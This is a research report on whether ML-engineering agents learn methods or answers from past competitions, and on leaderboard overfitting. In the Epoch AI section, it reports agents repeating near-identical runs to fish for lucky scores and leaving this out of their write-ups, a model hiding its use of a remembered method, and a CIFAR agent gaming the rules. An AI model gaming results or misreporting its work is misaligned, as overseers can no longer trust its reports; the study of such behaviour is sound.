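Guo and colleagues chose several recent Kaggle contests involving text, tables or time series. They collected the winning teams' reports and the code of top-ranked entries, then used GPT-3.5 to summarise the code in words. To match this material to a new task, DS-Agent converts the task description and each stored case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates their cosine similarity:

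similarity(t, c) = E(t) · E(c) ÷ (|E(t)| × |E(c)|)

Here E(t) and E(c) are the lists for the task and the case. The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. A forecasting task will therefore tend to bring up reports from earlier forecasting contests.

DS-Agent has the language model rank the most similar cases by how useful they look. It plans an experiment from the top case, writes the code and runs it. The result goes into the next ranking, so a case that looked relevant but didn't help can drop down the list. If the new program improves on earlier ones, DS-Agent adds it to the library.

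The team tested how much the cases helped on 12 tasks with GPT-4. They ranked the runs of three versions of the agent by score and averaged each version's best rank, so lower is better. The full agent averaged 2.08, compared with 2.58 for the version that couldn't re-rank cases after seeing results and 3.41 for the version with no cases.

A second experiment used a simpler version that gets one attempt and one stored program from a similar task. GPT-4 wrote code that ran without errors 99% of the time with this help, compared with at most 60% with no example or a random one. The small open model Mixtral improved from 6% to 31%.

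The choice of example was crucial. This table shows each method's average rank over 18 other tasks, where lower is again better:

| Model | No example | Random example | Similar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.8 | 35.0 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 12.7 |

A random worked example made almost no difference to GPT-4 and made GPT-3.5 worse. GPT-3.5 also did worse with several examples than with one. A complete program helped more than a written summary of good ideas. Both models are now old, and newer ones can probably make better use of a loosely related example. The results still suggest that a small library of examples is of limited use if most new tasks are unlike anything in it.

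Nam and colleagues point out that DS-Agent's library had no cases for image or audio classification, and somebody would have had to add them by hand. Researchers still use this approach, however. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) applies it to R&D-Agent with a small model that can run locally.

KAPSO, one of the systems in the leaderboard dispute, automatically builds a much larger library from more than 2,000 widely used repositories of data and machine learning code (Nadafian, Mohammadshahi and Yazdani, *KAPSO*, 2026). It turns each repository into four types of wiki page, which cover general principles, implementations, rules of thumb, and the software environment the code needs. Links between the pages show, for example, which implementation uses which rule of thumb.

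Given a new goal, KAPSO first looks for a whole repository to start from. If its confidence in the best match is above a threshold, it copies and modifies that code. Otherwise, it starts from a basic template. It then retrieves relevant pages, and after a failure it looks for pages about that kind of error. It also records lessons from its own experiments for later use.

KAPSO's 50.7% on MLE-bench is weak evidence of this library's value, because Nadafian and colleagues report only the complete system's scores, although they list ablations among their contributions. Their comparison with R&D-Agent doesn't isolate the library's effect either, because the two systems used different language models and KAPSO had feedback from the test.

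In *MLEvolve*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a short guide to suitable models for each type of task, with advice on using them. They compiled the guide from open-source code and competition sites. The agent matches keywords in the task description to entries in the guide and may use what it finds in its first draft.

MLEvolve also records every plan it tries and what happened. To search these records, it ranks them once by shared keywords and once by similarity of meaning, then combines the two rankings:

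score = a ÷ (k + keyword rank) + (1 − a) ÷ (k + meaning rank)

The constant a sets the weight of each ranking, and k keeps first place in a single ranking from counting too much. When a program crashes, the agent searches with the error message to find how it fixed a similar error earlier.

When Du, Yan and colleagues removed both the guide and the records, the agent's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite fell from 81.8% to 68.2%, or from 18 contests to 15. On a separate set of nine contests, removing either one alone reduced the number of medals from six to four. Both kinds of memory appear to help, but differences of two or three contests are too small to show by how much. The records don't depend on anybody else's solutions, so only the drop from removing the guide is evidence for the value of past human work.

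Libraries can also hold lessons from particular winning solutions, as in MLE-InsightForge, which Jin and colleagues built from gold-medal entries.

### Training on scores

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and a formula converts the score into a number called the reward. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely and those that led to low rewards less likely. After enough tasks, the model should make better choices in general, including in a new contest, without looking anything up.

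Raw contest scores make poor rewards, because each contest has its own metric. Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, solved this with the human leaderboard. They turned more than 200 Kaggle contests into practice environments, 150 for training and 50 for testing, and defined the reward as:

reward = 1 − p ÷ N

Here p is the position the submission would have taken and N is the number of entries on the leaderboard. The final reward averages the rewards from the public and private leaderboards. In a contest with 2,000 entries, an agent that improves from 1,500th to 1,000th place raises its reward from 0.25 to 0.50. A reward based only on medals would be the same for both positions, so the agent could not tell that it was making progress.

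An agent in MLE-Dojo can request information about the task, test code cheaply, run a full program, review what it has done or start again. Every full run that produces a valid submission returns a score, unlike in MLE-bench. Qiang and colleagues used the environments to test eight existing models but didn't report training one. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat 62% of human entrants on average in contests from MLE-bench Lite, and between 38% and 43% in the other categories. Agents could submit as often as their 15 steps allowed and see the score each time, so these figures probably overstate how well they would do in a real contest.

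Training an agent on such tasks is slow because the agent must train a model before there is anything to grade, whereas ordinary code can be checked in moments by running tests. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that earlier work allowed up to 24 hours for a single task, and introduces small artificial tasks that run faster. *ML-Agent* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on only nine tasks and tested it on ten others.

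*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what a small model can gain. The team started with a model that has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. To create many of the training tasks, language-model agents selected old Kaggle contests with at least 50 teams, downloaded the data, set aside some of the labelled examples as a hidden test, and wrote the grading code. Other agents ran each task and sent back errors for repair. This produced 160 tasks, six of which human reviewers rejected because of faulty labels or grading. The team added 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo and removed any that overlapped with MLE-bench. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes another model trained on tasks from the same kind of pipeline.

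Before training the model with rewards, Du, Shi and colleagues trained it to imitate successful work by other models. Some of the demonstrations were general and covered coding and tool use. The specialised ones came from GLM-5.2's 412 attempts at contests and from 224 attempts at scientific tasks by GLM-5.2 and another model. If an attempt got much worse after its best submission, the team cut off the later part so that the model wouldn't imitate it.

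Reinforcement learning came last. Each time the model finishes an experiment, all its decisions since the previous result receive the same reward:

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model's code or actions cause an error | −1.0 |
| No error, but nothing to grade | −0.6 |
| Valid submission, no medal | −0.4 + T |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 + T |
| Gold | 2.0 + T |

T is 0.2 if the submission beats the previous valid one, −0.2 if it is worse, and 0 if it is equal or if there is no previous valid one. Suppose the first program crashes, the second works but earns no medal, the third is better but still earns none, and the fourth wins bronze. The rewards are −1.0, −0.4, −0.2 and 1.2. Training makes the choices behind the first three programs less likely, especially those behind the crash. Because the agent gets a reward after every experiment, training doesn't have to wait for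 a 12-hour attempt to end.

The medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose at each stage:

| Training completed | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% |
| General demonstrations | 47.0% |
| Contest and science demonstrations | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.7% |

The final score matches those of the much larger models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold. The tie is approximate, since one contest is worth 4.5 percentage points and the larger models' scores appear to come from single runs. Only GPT-5.6 Sol did better, with 77.3%. The best other model of the same size as MLExpert scored 47.0%. In Claude Code, MLExpert scored 69.7% and GLM-5.3 scored 77.3%.

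Most of the improvement came from imitating demonstrations, which added 24.2 points, while reinforcement learning added 10.6. The details of the reward also mattered. Two standard methods that wait for the whole attempt to finish lowered the medal rate from the 62.1% the model had already reached to 56.1% and 60.6%. Removing T from the reward gave a medal rate of 66.7%.

MLExpert also improved at tasks outside Kaggle. In one test, it designed a scaffold to help a small, fixed model solve competition mathematics problems. The small model solved 43.7% of new problems with MLExpert's scaffold and 23.3% with the original model's. The version trained only on demonstrations reached 38.1%, so imitation accounts for most of this gain too. On ten tasks from published scientific papers, MLExpert clearly beat the published result in five, while the original model did so in none. Its training included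 similar tasks with different data, so the mathematics test is better evidence that the skill transfers to unfamiliar work.

### What each route requires

Pretraining, web search and stored libraries all depend on people publishing code or explanations. The material needn't come from the same contest, or even from Kaggle, as KAPSO's library shows. The agent also needs a way to score its attempts, or it can't tell whether a borrowed method has helped.

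Reinforcement learning can work with only tasks and a grader, but the systems above used more. MLE-Dojo's reward requires a human ranking, and MLExpert's requires medal thresholds, which come from such a ranking. Developers in a field without rankings could reward improvement over a simple baseline, but they would have to decide themselves how much improvement counts as good.

MLExpert also needed demonstrations, and its original model had learned to code in pretraining. But other models produced the contest demonstrations by attempting the tasks, and the team used the graders to select the best parts. So a field with good tasks and a reliable grader could produce its own worked examples if an existing model can already solve some of the tasks.

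## Do solved competitions teach agents methods or answers?

An agent may win a medal in an old contest because it has learned methods for solving that kind of problem, or because it remembers what won that contest. Only the methods carry over to new contests, so the difference matters to anyone who wants agents to work on unsolved problems. Researchers have looked for signs that models remember old contests. They have also given agents past solutions to see how much these help with the same problem and with different ones.

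### Tests for memorised answers

Models can memorise contest data exactly. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model (the version before assistant training) the first few rows of data from Kaggle's practice contest on Titanic passengers, and it reproduced several more real rows. MLE-bench's rules forbid agents to fill in answers from memory, but the benchmark could still be vulnerable because many of its hidden test sets come from Kaggle's public training data, which include the answers.

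Remembered strategies are harder to detect than remembered data, because a good strategy looks the same whether the model worked it out or recalled it. Chan and colleagues ran two tests for this on GPT-4o in 2024.

One test compared the model's scores with its familiarity with each contest. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text it saw in training. Chan and colleagues defined a model's familiarity with a document as the average probability it gives to the document's tokens:

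familiarity = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is that of the second token given the first, and so on. A four-token sentence with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 has a familiarity of 0.6. For each contest, the team averaged the familiarity of the contest page and the five most popular discussion posts, which winners usually wrote. If GPT-4o relied on remembered strategies, it should have done better in more familiar contests, but its performance did not correlate with familiarity.

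In the other test, the team disguised the contests by rewriting all 75 descriptions by hand, removing each contest's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold earned medals in 8.4% of the disguised contests, compared with 8.5% of the originals.

These results make it unlikely that memory explains most of GPT-4o's medals, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The two medal rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the disguise could have lowered the agent's rate by about two points, or a quarter of its medals, without the test detecting it. Only the descriptions changed, so the agent could still have recognised a contest from its data. The familiarity test could also miss an effect if the most discussed contests are also the hardest.

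Both tests used a model that won few medals, and a stronger model may be better at using what it remembers. OpenAI has since reported that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software engineering tasks it published in August 2024, is increasingly contaminated, and it recommends a different benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). Those tasks don't come from Kaggle, but they also have public solutions that a model can learn in training.

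Tests like these can't settle individual cases either. In the dispute over Cobra Agent, neither a familiarity score nor a disguised description would show whether the model remembered the winning design.

### Advice from other contests

A more direct test of whether the record teaches methods is to hide everything about one contest and give the agent lessons from others. Jin and colleagues did this in October 2026. They sorted their 160 Kaggle contests into 12 domains, such as medical images and quantitative finance, by comparing the contest descriptions. They held out one recent contest with fast-running solutions from each domain as a target and used the other 148 as sources. They call the benchmark MLE-InsightBench.

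Removing a target's own solutions isn't always enough. Kaggle's AI Mathematical Olympiad is a series of contests, and a gold-medal notebook from the second reuses code from the winner of the first. If the first contest were a target, an agent could find part of its winning solution in the second contest's materials. Jin and colleagues therefore excluded any source that a target could have influenced. They kept earlier editions of the same series, since a human entrant could also have learned from those.

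An agent called MLE-InsightForge, running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then read the winners' notebooks and writeups from the source contests. It was able to follow links in them, but a blacklist of 1,985 address patterns kept it away from pages about the targets. For $903 in model fees, it produced three kinds of advice:

- **Competition insights**, one for each of the 148 sources, describe the decisions that set the winning solutions apart and the conditions in which they worked.
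- **Domain insights**, one for each of the 12 domains, combine the lessons that apply to more than one contest.
- **Improvement insights** match a problem that entrants ran into with the change that fixed it. The agent found 1,068 of these and merged them into 16.

Each piece of advice gives a condition, an action and usually a reason. For example, when outside data reach the forecaster late, the advice is to match each figure in the training data to the date it became available, because otherwise the program trains on information from the future. An agent can skip any advice whose condition doesn't hold.

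The agent that attempted the 12 targets used a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a scaffold that can return to earlier programs, much like AIDE. It had 12 hours, one GPU and no web search. It received the advice for the target's domain and all 16 improvement insights in one of two formats. In the "playbook" format, its instructions included the full text. In the "skills" format, it saw the name and a short description of each improvement insight and could open the ones it wanted, while the domain advice still appeared in full. The team also tested the domain advice alone and the improvement insights alone, both as playbooks. Each condition had 72 runs, six per target.

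| Advice | Average normalized score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.302 |
| Domain insights only | 0.595 |
| Competition insights only | 0.608 |
| Improvement insights only | 0.611 |
| All three, as a playbook | 0.673 |
| All three, as skills | 0.676 |

With skills, the average score rose on all 12 targets, and the rise was statistically significant on 11. Agents with skills matched the best validation score of agents without advice in 80 minutes, and agents with the playbook matched it in 40.

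### What the 123.9% gain means

Jin and colleagues describe the rise from 0.302 to 0.676 as an improvement of 123.9%. This does not mean that the agent's predictions became more than twice as accurate. Before averaging, the team put the scores from different metrics on a common scale:

normalized score = (score − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

Here "worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest scores among the 18 runs on that target that had either no advice, skills or the full playbook. For metrics where lower is better, the team first reverses the scores. A normalized score of 0.302 means that the average run without advice was 30% of the way from the worst run to the best. The 123.9% is the increase in this score as a percentage of 0.302.

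The effect of this scale is clearest in Image Matching 2025, where the reported gain from skills is 680.8%. The average score on the contest's own metric rose from 21.1 to 35.2, an increase of 67%. The published figures imply that the worst run scored about 19.0. The average run without skills was 2.1 points above that, and the average run with skills was 16.2 points above it, nearly eight times as far. If the bottom of the scale had been 11, the same two averages would have given a gain of 140%.

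The percentages therefore depend heavily on how badly the worst run went, so comparing them between contests or with results from other benchmarks makes little sense. The direction of the results is more secure, because the team's significance tests use only the ranking of the runs, which the scale doesn't change.

### Which advice helped

On its own, each kind of advice produced about four fifths of the full playbook's gain. Jin and colleagues call the three kinds complementary because the combination scored higher and helped more consistently. After they corrected for 12 comparisons per condition, the full playbook gave a significant gain on 10 targets, compared with two for domain insights alone, four for competition insights alone and none for improvement insights alone.

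Still, the three kinds of advice evidently overlap a great deal. They may contain many of the same lessons, since they come from the same winners. Almost any advice may also make the agent work harder. Without advice, it used about 20,000 reasoning tokens per attempt and stopped after 228 minutes on average, well before the 12-hour limit. With any kind of advice, it used 67,000 to 78,000 tokens and worked for 282 to 337 minutes. The experiment didn't test irrelevant or generic advice, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the extra effort.

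Agents with skills opened one or more of them in only 19 of the 72 runs, and in 14 of those they opened a competition insight. So most of the gain must have come from text that every agent saw at the start, namely the full domain insight and the short descriptions of everything else. Agents could see from the descriptions what problem each item deals with, so a list of common problems may be useful even to an agent that never looks up the solutions.

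Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on two of the targets. They chose the one with the largest gain and the only one without a significant gain, POG Series S01E01. This table gives average scores on each contest's own metric:

| Target | Advice | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Matching 2025 (higher is better) | None | 21.1 | 42.8 |
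| | Skills | 35.2 | 52.0 |
| | Playbook | 33.8 | 49.9 |
| POG Series S01E01 (lower is better) | None | 0.0255 | 0.0261 |
| | Skills | 0.0249 | 0.0251 |
| | Playbook | 0.0273 | 0.0253 |

In Image Matching, the advice raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from just below the gold-medal threshold of 43.34 to well above it. The model opened at least one skill in all 12 runs where skills were available. But switching models made a bigger difference than adding advice, since GPT-6.1 Sol without advice easily beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash with it.

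In POG Series S01E01, advice had no significant effect on either model, and neither reached the median human score of 0.0168. This target belongs to a group of contests that didn't fit any domain, so the contests that supplied its domain advice may have had little in common with it. That would explain why the advice didn't help. This is a guess based on only one such target, but it fits Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that a random worked example did almost nothing for GPT-4.

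Both models' pretraining data may have included solutions to the targets. This can't explain the gain by itself, because the agents without advice used the same models. But the advice may have helped a model retrieve a solution from that data, and the experiment can't rule that out.

### The energy forecasting contest

Energy Behavior of Prosumers, one of the targets, shows in detail how advice from unrelated contests can help. Entrants forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels will produce and consume each hour. The data include weather forecasts, energy prices and the capacity of each customer's panels. The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the forecast and the true value.

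During the test, entrants receive the data one day at a time, and the latest electricity readings and customer details are always two days old. The agent's error averaged 228 across six runs without advice (95% margin ±77) and 65 with advice (±6). Every run with advice beat the best run without it.

To explain the difference, Jin and colleagues compared one program from each condition. The program without advice averaged recent readings, up to two hours before the time being forecast. This worked in training because the data contain the complete history. In the test, a forecast for 6 p.m. on Thursday would need readings up to 4 p.m. that day, but the newest available were from Tuesday, so the program filled the gaps with zeros. It also needed customer details from the same day, which weren't available either.

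The agent could not detect this from its validation data, which also came from the complete history. The program's error was 29 in validation but 234 on the test.

The program with advice differed in three ways:

1. It used only readings that were at least 48 hours old.
2. It predicted production per unit of solar capacity and then multiplied by the customer's capacity, which allows for customers adding panels over time.
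3. It used customer details from two days earlier, both in training and in the test.

Its validation error was slightly worse, at 32, but its test error was only 57. An agent choosing between the two programs by validation error would have picked the wrong one. Across all 12 targets, the advice also raised normalized validation scores much less than test scores (from 0.468 to 0.575 with skills), which suggests that it helped partly by preventing mistakes that validation doesn't reveal.

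The four source contests in this domain asked for forecasts of COVID-19 cases, retail sales and the number of very small businesses in each American county. None was about energy. In the small-business contest, entrants could use census figures, which come out some time after the period they describe. A program that used each figure before its publication date would look better in testing than it could be in a real forecast. The contest also measured businesses per head of population, so revisions to the population figures could look like changes in business activity. The advice about delayed data and about capacity came from items like these.

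This is good evidence that the record can teach methods, because no contest about retail sales or small businesses contains the answer to a contest about solar panels. The explanation comes from a single pair of programs, so other differences may have mattered in other runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pretraining data probably also included the rule that a forecast should use only information available when it is made. If so, the advice got the model to apply the rule at the right time rather than teaching it something new.

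### When the agent has the solution

The opposite experiment gives an agent the winning idea for the problem it is working on. If solved competitions mainly supply answers, that idea should be enough for the agent to match the winner.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls to 3.28 on held-out web text. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes in June 2024 to less than three in May 2025. The contest is unusually well documented. Each of the 21 successive records from that period builds on the last and comes with a program, a measured time and a summary of what changed.

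Some of the speedrun's ideas have proved useful elsewhere. One is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 both use it. METR also counts four contributions to the speedrun credited to AI agents as of April 2026.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each one, the agent gets the program behind one record and has to match the next. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

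share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one was 8 and the agent achieves 9, the agent has recovered half of the speed-up. In some runs the agent also got hints about the change behind the new record, in the form of pseudocode (a simplified outline of the code), a plain-English description or a short imitation of a research paper.

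The team tested four models from early 2025 in several versions of AIDE's search. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. With hints, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, recovering 46% when it had all three. Using the same search method, it recovered 43% given only the pseudocode, 25% given only the imitation paper and 17% given only the plain description. The form in which a solution is presented therefore matters a great deal, as Guo and colleagues also found.

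A single hint usually made the open model DeepSeek-R1 perform worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make complicated changes and introduced errors, whereas without hints it often left the program alone. With all three hints, it recovered up to 41%.

More information didn't always help o3-mini either. One record used a new software module, FlexAttention, which the models may not have seen in training. When the team added documentation with examples, o3-mini's share of that speed-up fell from 10% to 6%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 9% to 7%.

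Errors also built up when agents had to continue from their own work. In the main tests, every task started from a human-written program. In a separate test, o3-mini had all the hints but started each task from the program it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

Many of the records may have been public before the models finished training, so the models could have seen the solutions in pretraining as well as in the hints. They still recovered less than half of the speed-up on average, so knowing a solution did not mean these models could use it well.

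### Known methods and new ones

Newer models are much better at this sort of work. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes running two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, for about two weeks on another version of the speedrun. The agents had to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, changing only the optimizer and related settings. Both could read the code that human entrants had published.

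The agents ran about 10,000 experiments. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. Human entrants overtook the agents during the run, and the agents regained the lead by building on the new human methods. Claude Code's final program relied on Contra-Muon, an optimizer that a human entrant had published. Claude Code came across it only after the company restarted the agent.

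Prime Intellect also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. Both agents proposed plenty of ideas, but none improved on the starting program. The company concluded that the agents were good at tuning and combining methods, but needed new human work to keep improving.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, then tested 18 models without access to the internet or the human work. The agents started with a program that took 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The best human entry took 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after nearly nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting program and the best human entry. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%.

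So a strong model can make most of the progress without looking at anyone else's entry, but this doesn't mean it invented the methods. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and all the successful components resembled ones in published research. The models had probably learned most of these in pretraining. Some models had more recent training data and may have known more of the relevant papers.

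Nearly all the models found the same good ideas, however, so knowledge of methods doesn't explain the large gaps between them. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad run or after their own code crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that had stopped helping, and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. Chance also played a part. Two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day, and the company usually continued only the best of at least three runs.

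*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a smaller experiment in which agents started from the record-holding program. They had to train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in less than the record of 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve the program. Fable cut the time to 1.828 seconds by reducing the size of the images, but it also broke the spirit of the rules in places, and people had to regrade its work.

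*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, provides the most direct comparison between inventing a method and knowing it. Agents had to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

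Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15% of that gain, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left its repeats out. Owen and Bye were able to exclude these gains only because they had the agents' working notes.

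By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its account of the work didn't mention SDPO, but the model had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of its score to memory. If they had seen only the score, they might have thought the model had invented the method.

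Knowing the method wasn't enough to match the original SDPO result. GPT-6 Astra fell short of it, and Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Both models are also newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, so some of GPT-6 Astra's advantage may have come from greater general ability. To control for this, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, changing only its knowledge of the method. Fable 5 also fell short of the paper's result.

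## What do competition records and leaderboards get wrong?

In Epoch AI's experiment, two agents made their training methods look better by repeating nearly identical runs until one scored well. Kaggle entrants can do something similar without meaning to. They see a public score after each submission and keep the programs that score best, some of which score well only by chance. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score gain that comes from this selection and disappears on new data.

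### Luck on the public leaderboard

Suppose a contest asks for yes-or-no answers, and the public leaderboard uses 100 of them. An entrant who flips a coin for every answer will get about 50 right, give or take five. If the entrant submits 100 sets of coin flips, the best will probably have about 62 right. The entrant now seems to have a method that is 62% accurate, but it will get only about half of the private answers right.

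Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that makes better use of the same feedback. The attacker keeps every random entry that got at least half of the answers right, then combines them by majority vote on each answer. In this example, each of those entries has about 54 answers right. The vote adds up their small advantages and gets about 71 right. A larger test set makes both tricks less effective:

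| Entry | Public score with 100 answers | Public score with 4,000 answers | Private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best of 100 guesses | 62% | 52% | 50% |
| Vote among the better guesses | 71% | 54% | 50% |

In general, the false gain from voting grows in proportion to √(k ÷ n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of answers behind the public score. Kaggle limits daily submissions, which keeps k down. In 2015 it also rounded scores to five decimal places, but this was much too fine to hide the differences the attack uses.

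Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, changes what the leaderboard shows. It works as follows when the score is an error rate:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as 0.01.
2. If a new submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the previous best again.

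If the best error so far is 0.30, a program with an error of 0.295 gets the reply 0.30, and one with an error of 0.283 gets 0.28. With this margin, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many programs the entrant submits. Most replies repeat a number that the entrant already knew, so they give the entrant very little to overfit. Blum and Hardt prove that the difference between the displayed score and the true performance of the entrant's best program is at most about:

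(log(k × n) ÷ n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 answers, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions raises this limit by about 13%, but multiplies the false gain on an ordinary leaderboard by about ten.

A fixed margin is difficult to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the data. It requires an improvement of more than s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two programs' errors on each example. They tried this version on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. When they compared the top ten public entries on the private data, only two of the other nine differed from the first by more than chance could explain, so the exact order at the top of a leaderboard may mean very little.

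The Ladder works less well when one person has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This could be a problem with agents because a developer can easily run many copies.

### Overfitting in real contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) measured how much adaptive overfitting occurred in 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compared every submission's public and private scores, because a program that has overfitted the public data should do worse on the private data.

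The most detailed results come from the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private accuracy rose together almost exactly. The average gap between them was within 2 percentage points in most contests, and it was negative about as often as positive, as one would expect from chance.

Five contests had larger gaps. One was on recognising surfaces from a robot's sensor data, and its organisers hadn't split the public and private data at random. The other four had very little test data. One had a public test set of 90 examples, two had private test sets of 100 and 209 examples, and the fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

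Roelofs and colleagues then looked only at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. The gaps varied more, but in the largest contests they were still about one percentage point. A statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, particularly among the top submissions. However, some of these contests had more than 100,000 test examples, so the test could detect differences too small to matter. The team suggests 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

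The other 86 contests, which used metrics such as AUC, showed a similar pattern, but Kaggle's archive doesn't have the data needed to run the same statistical test on them. The study didn't cover contests where entrants predict a quantity, such as a price.

Blum and Hardt offer an explanation for why people overfit so little, which is that an entrant who uses the public score only to check whether a new program clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Agents may not use scores so sparingly. The largest contest in the study had about 35,000 submissions across all entrants, while Prime Intellect's two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a model's best settings and found at least some overfitting of this kind in about 40% of runs.

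The human scores on old private leaderboards are mostly trustworthy, at least where the test set was large. Roelofs and colleagues' results provide much less evidence about the scores of an agent that can query a grader thousands of times.

### Publishing only the best score

A private leaderboard works because final scores come from data that competitors could not use to choose between programs. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, has no such final test. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival.

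*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. It found 27 private versions from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models in the ranking.

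As with the coin flips, the highest of several scores tends to be too high even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

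LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. It also rejected the paper's estimate that private testing could add 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation in which the paper's team had chosen the amount of random variation. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new visitors vote. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

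LMArena is probably right that the bias is well below 100 points. The paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Scores in the Cohere experiment had margins of about 20 points either way, which implies that the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. That is the difference between winning 50% and 53% of votes, but it is enough to pass several rivals in a crowded ranking.

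New votes gradually correct an inflated score, much as a private leaderboard does, but they don't reveal the results of versions a company withdrew. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring this. Without those results, outsiders can't see how many attempts a company needed or which changes made its model worse. LMArena promised to label a released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently.

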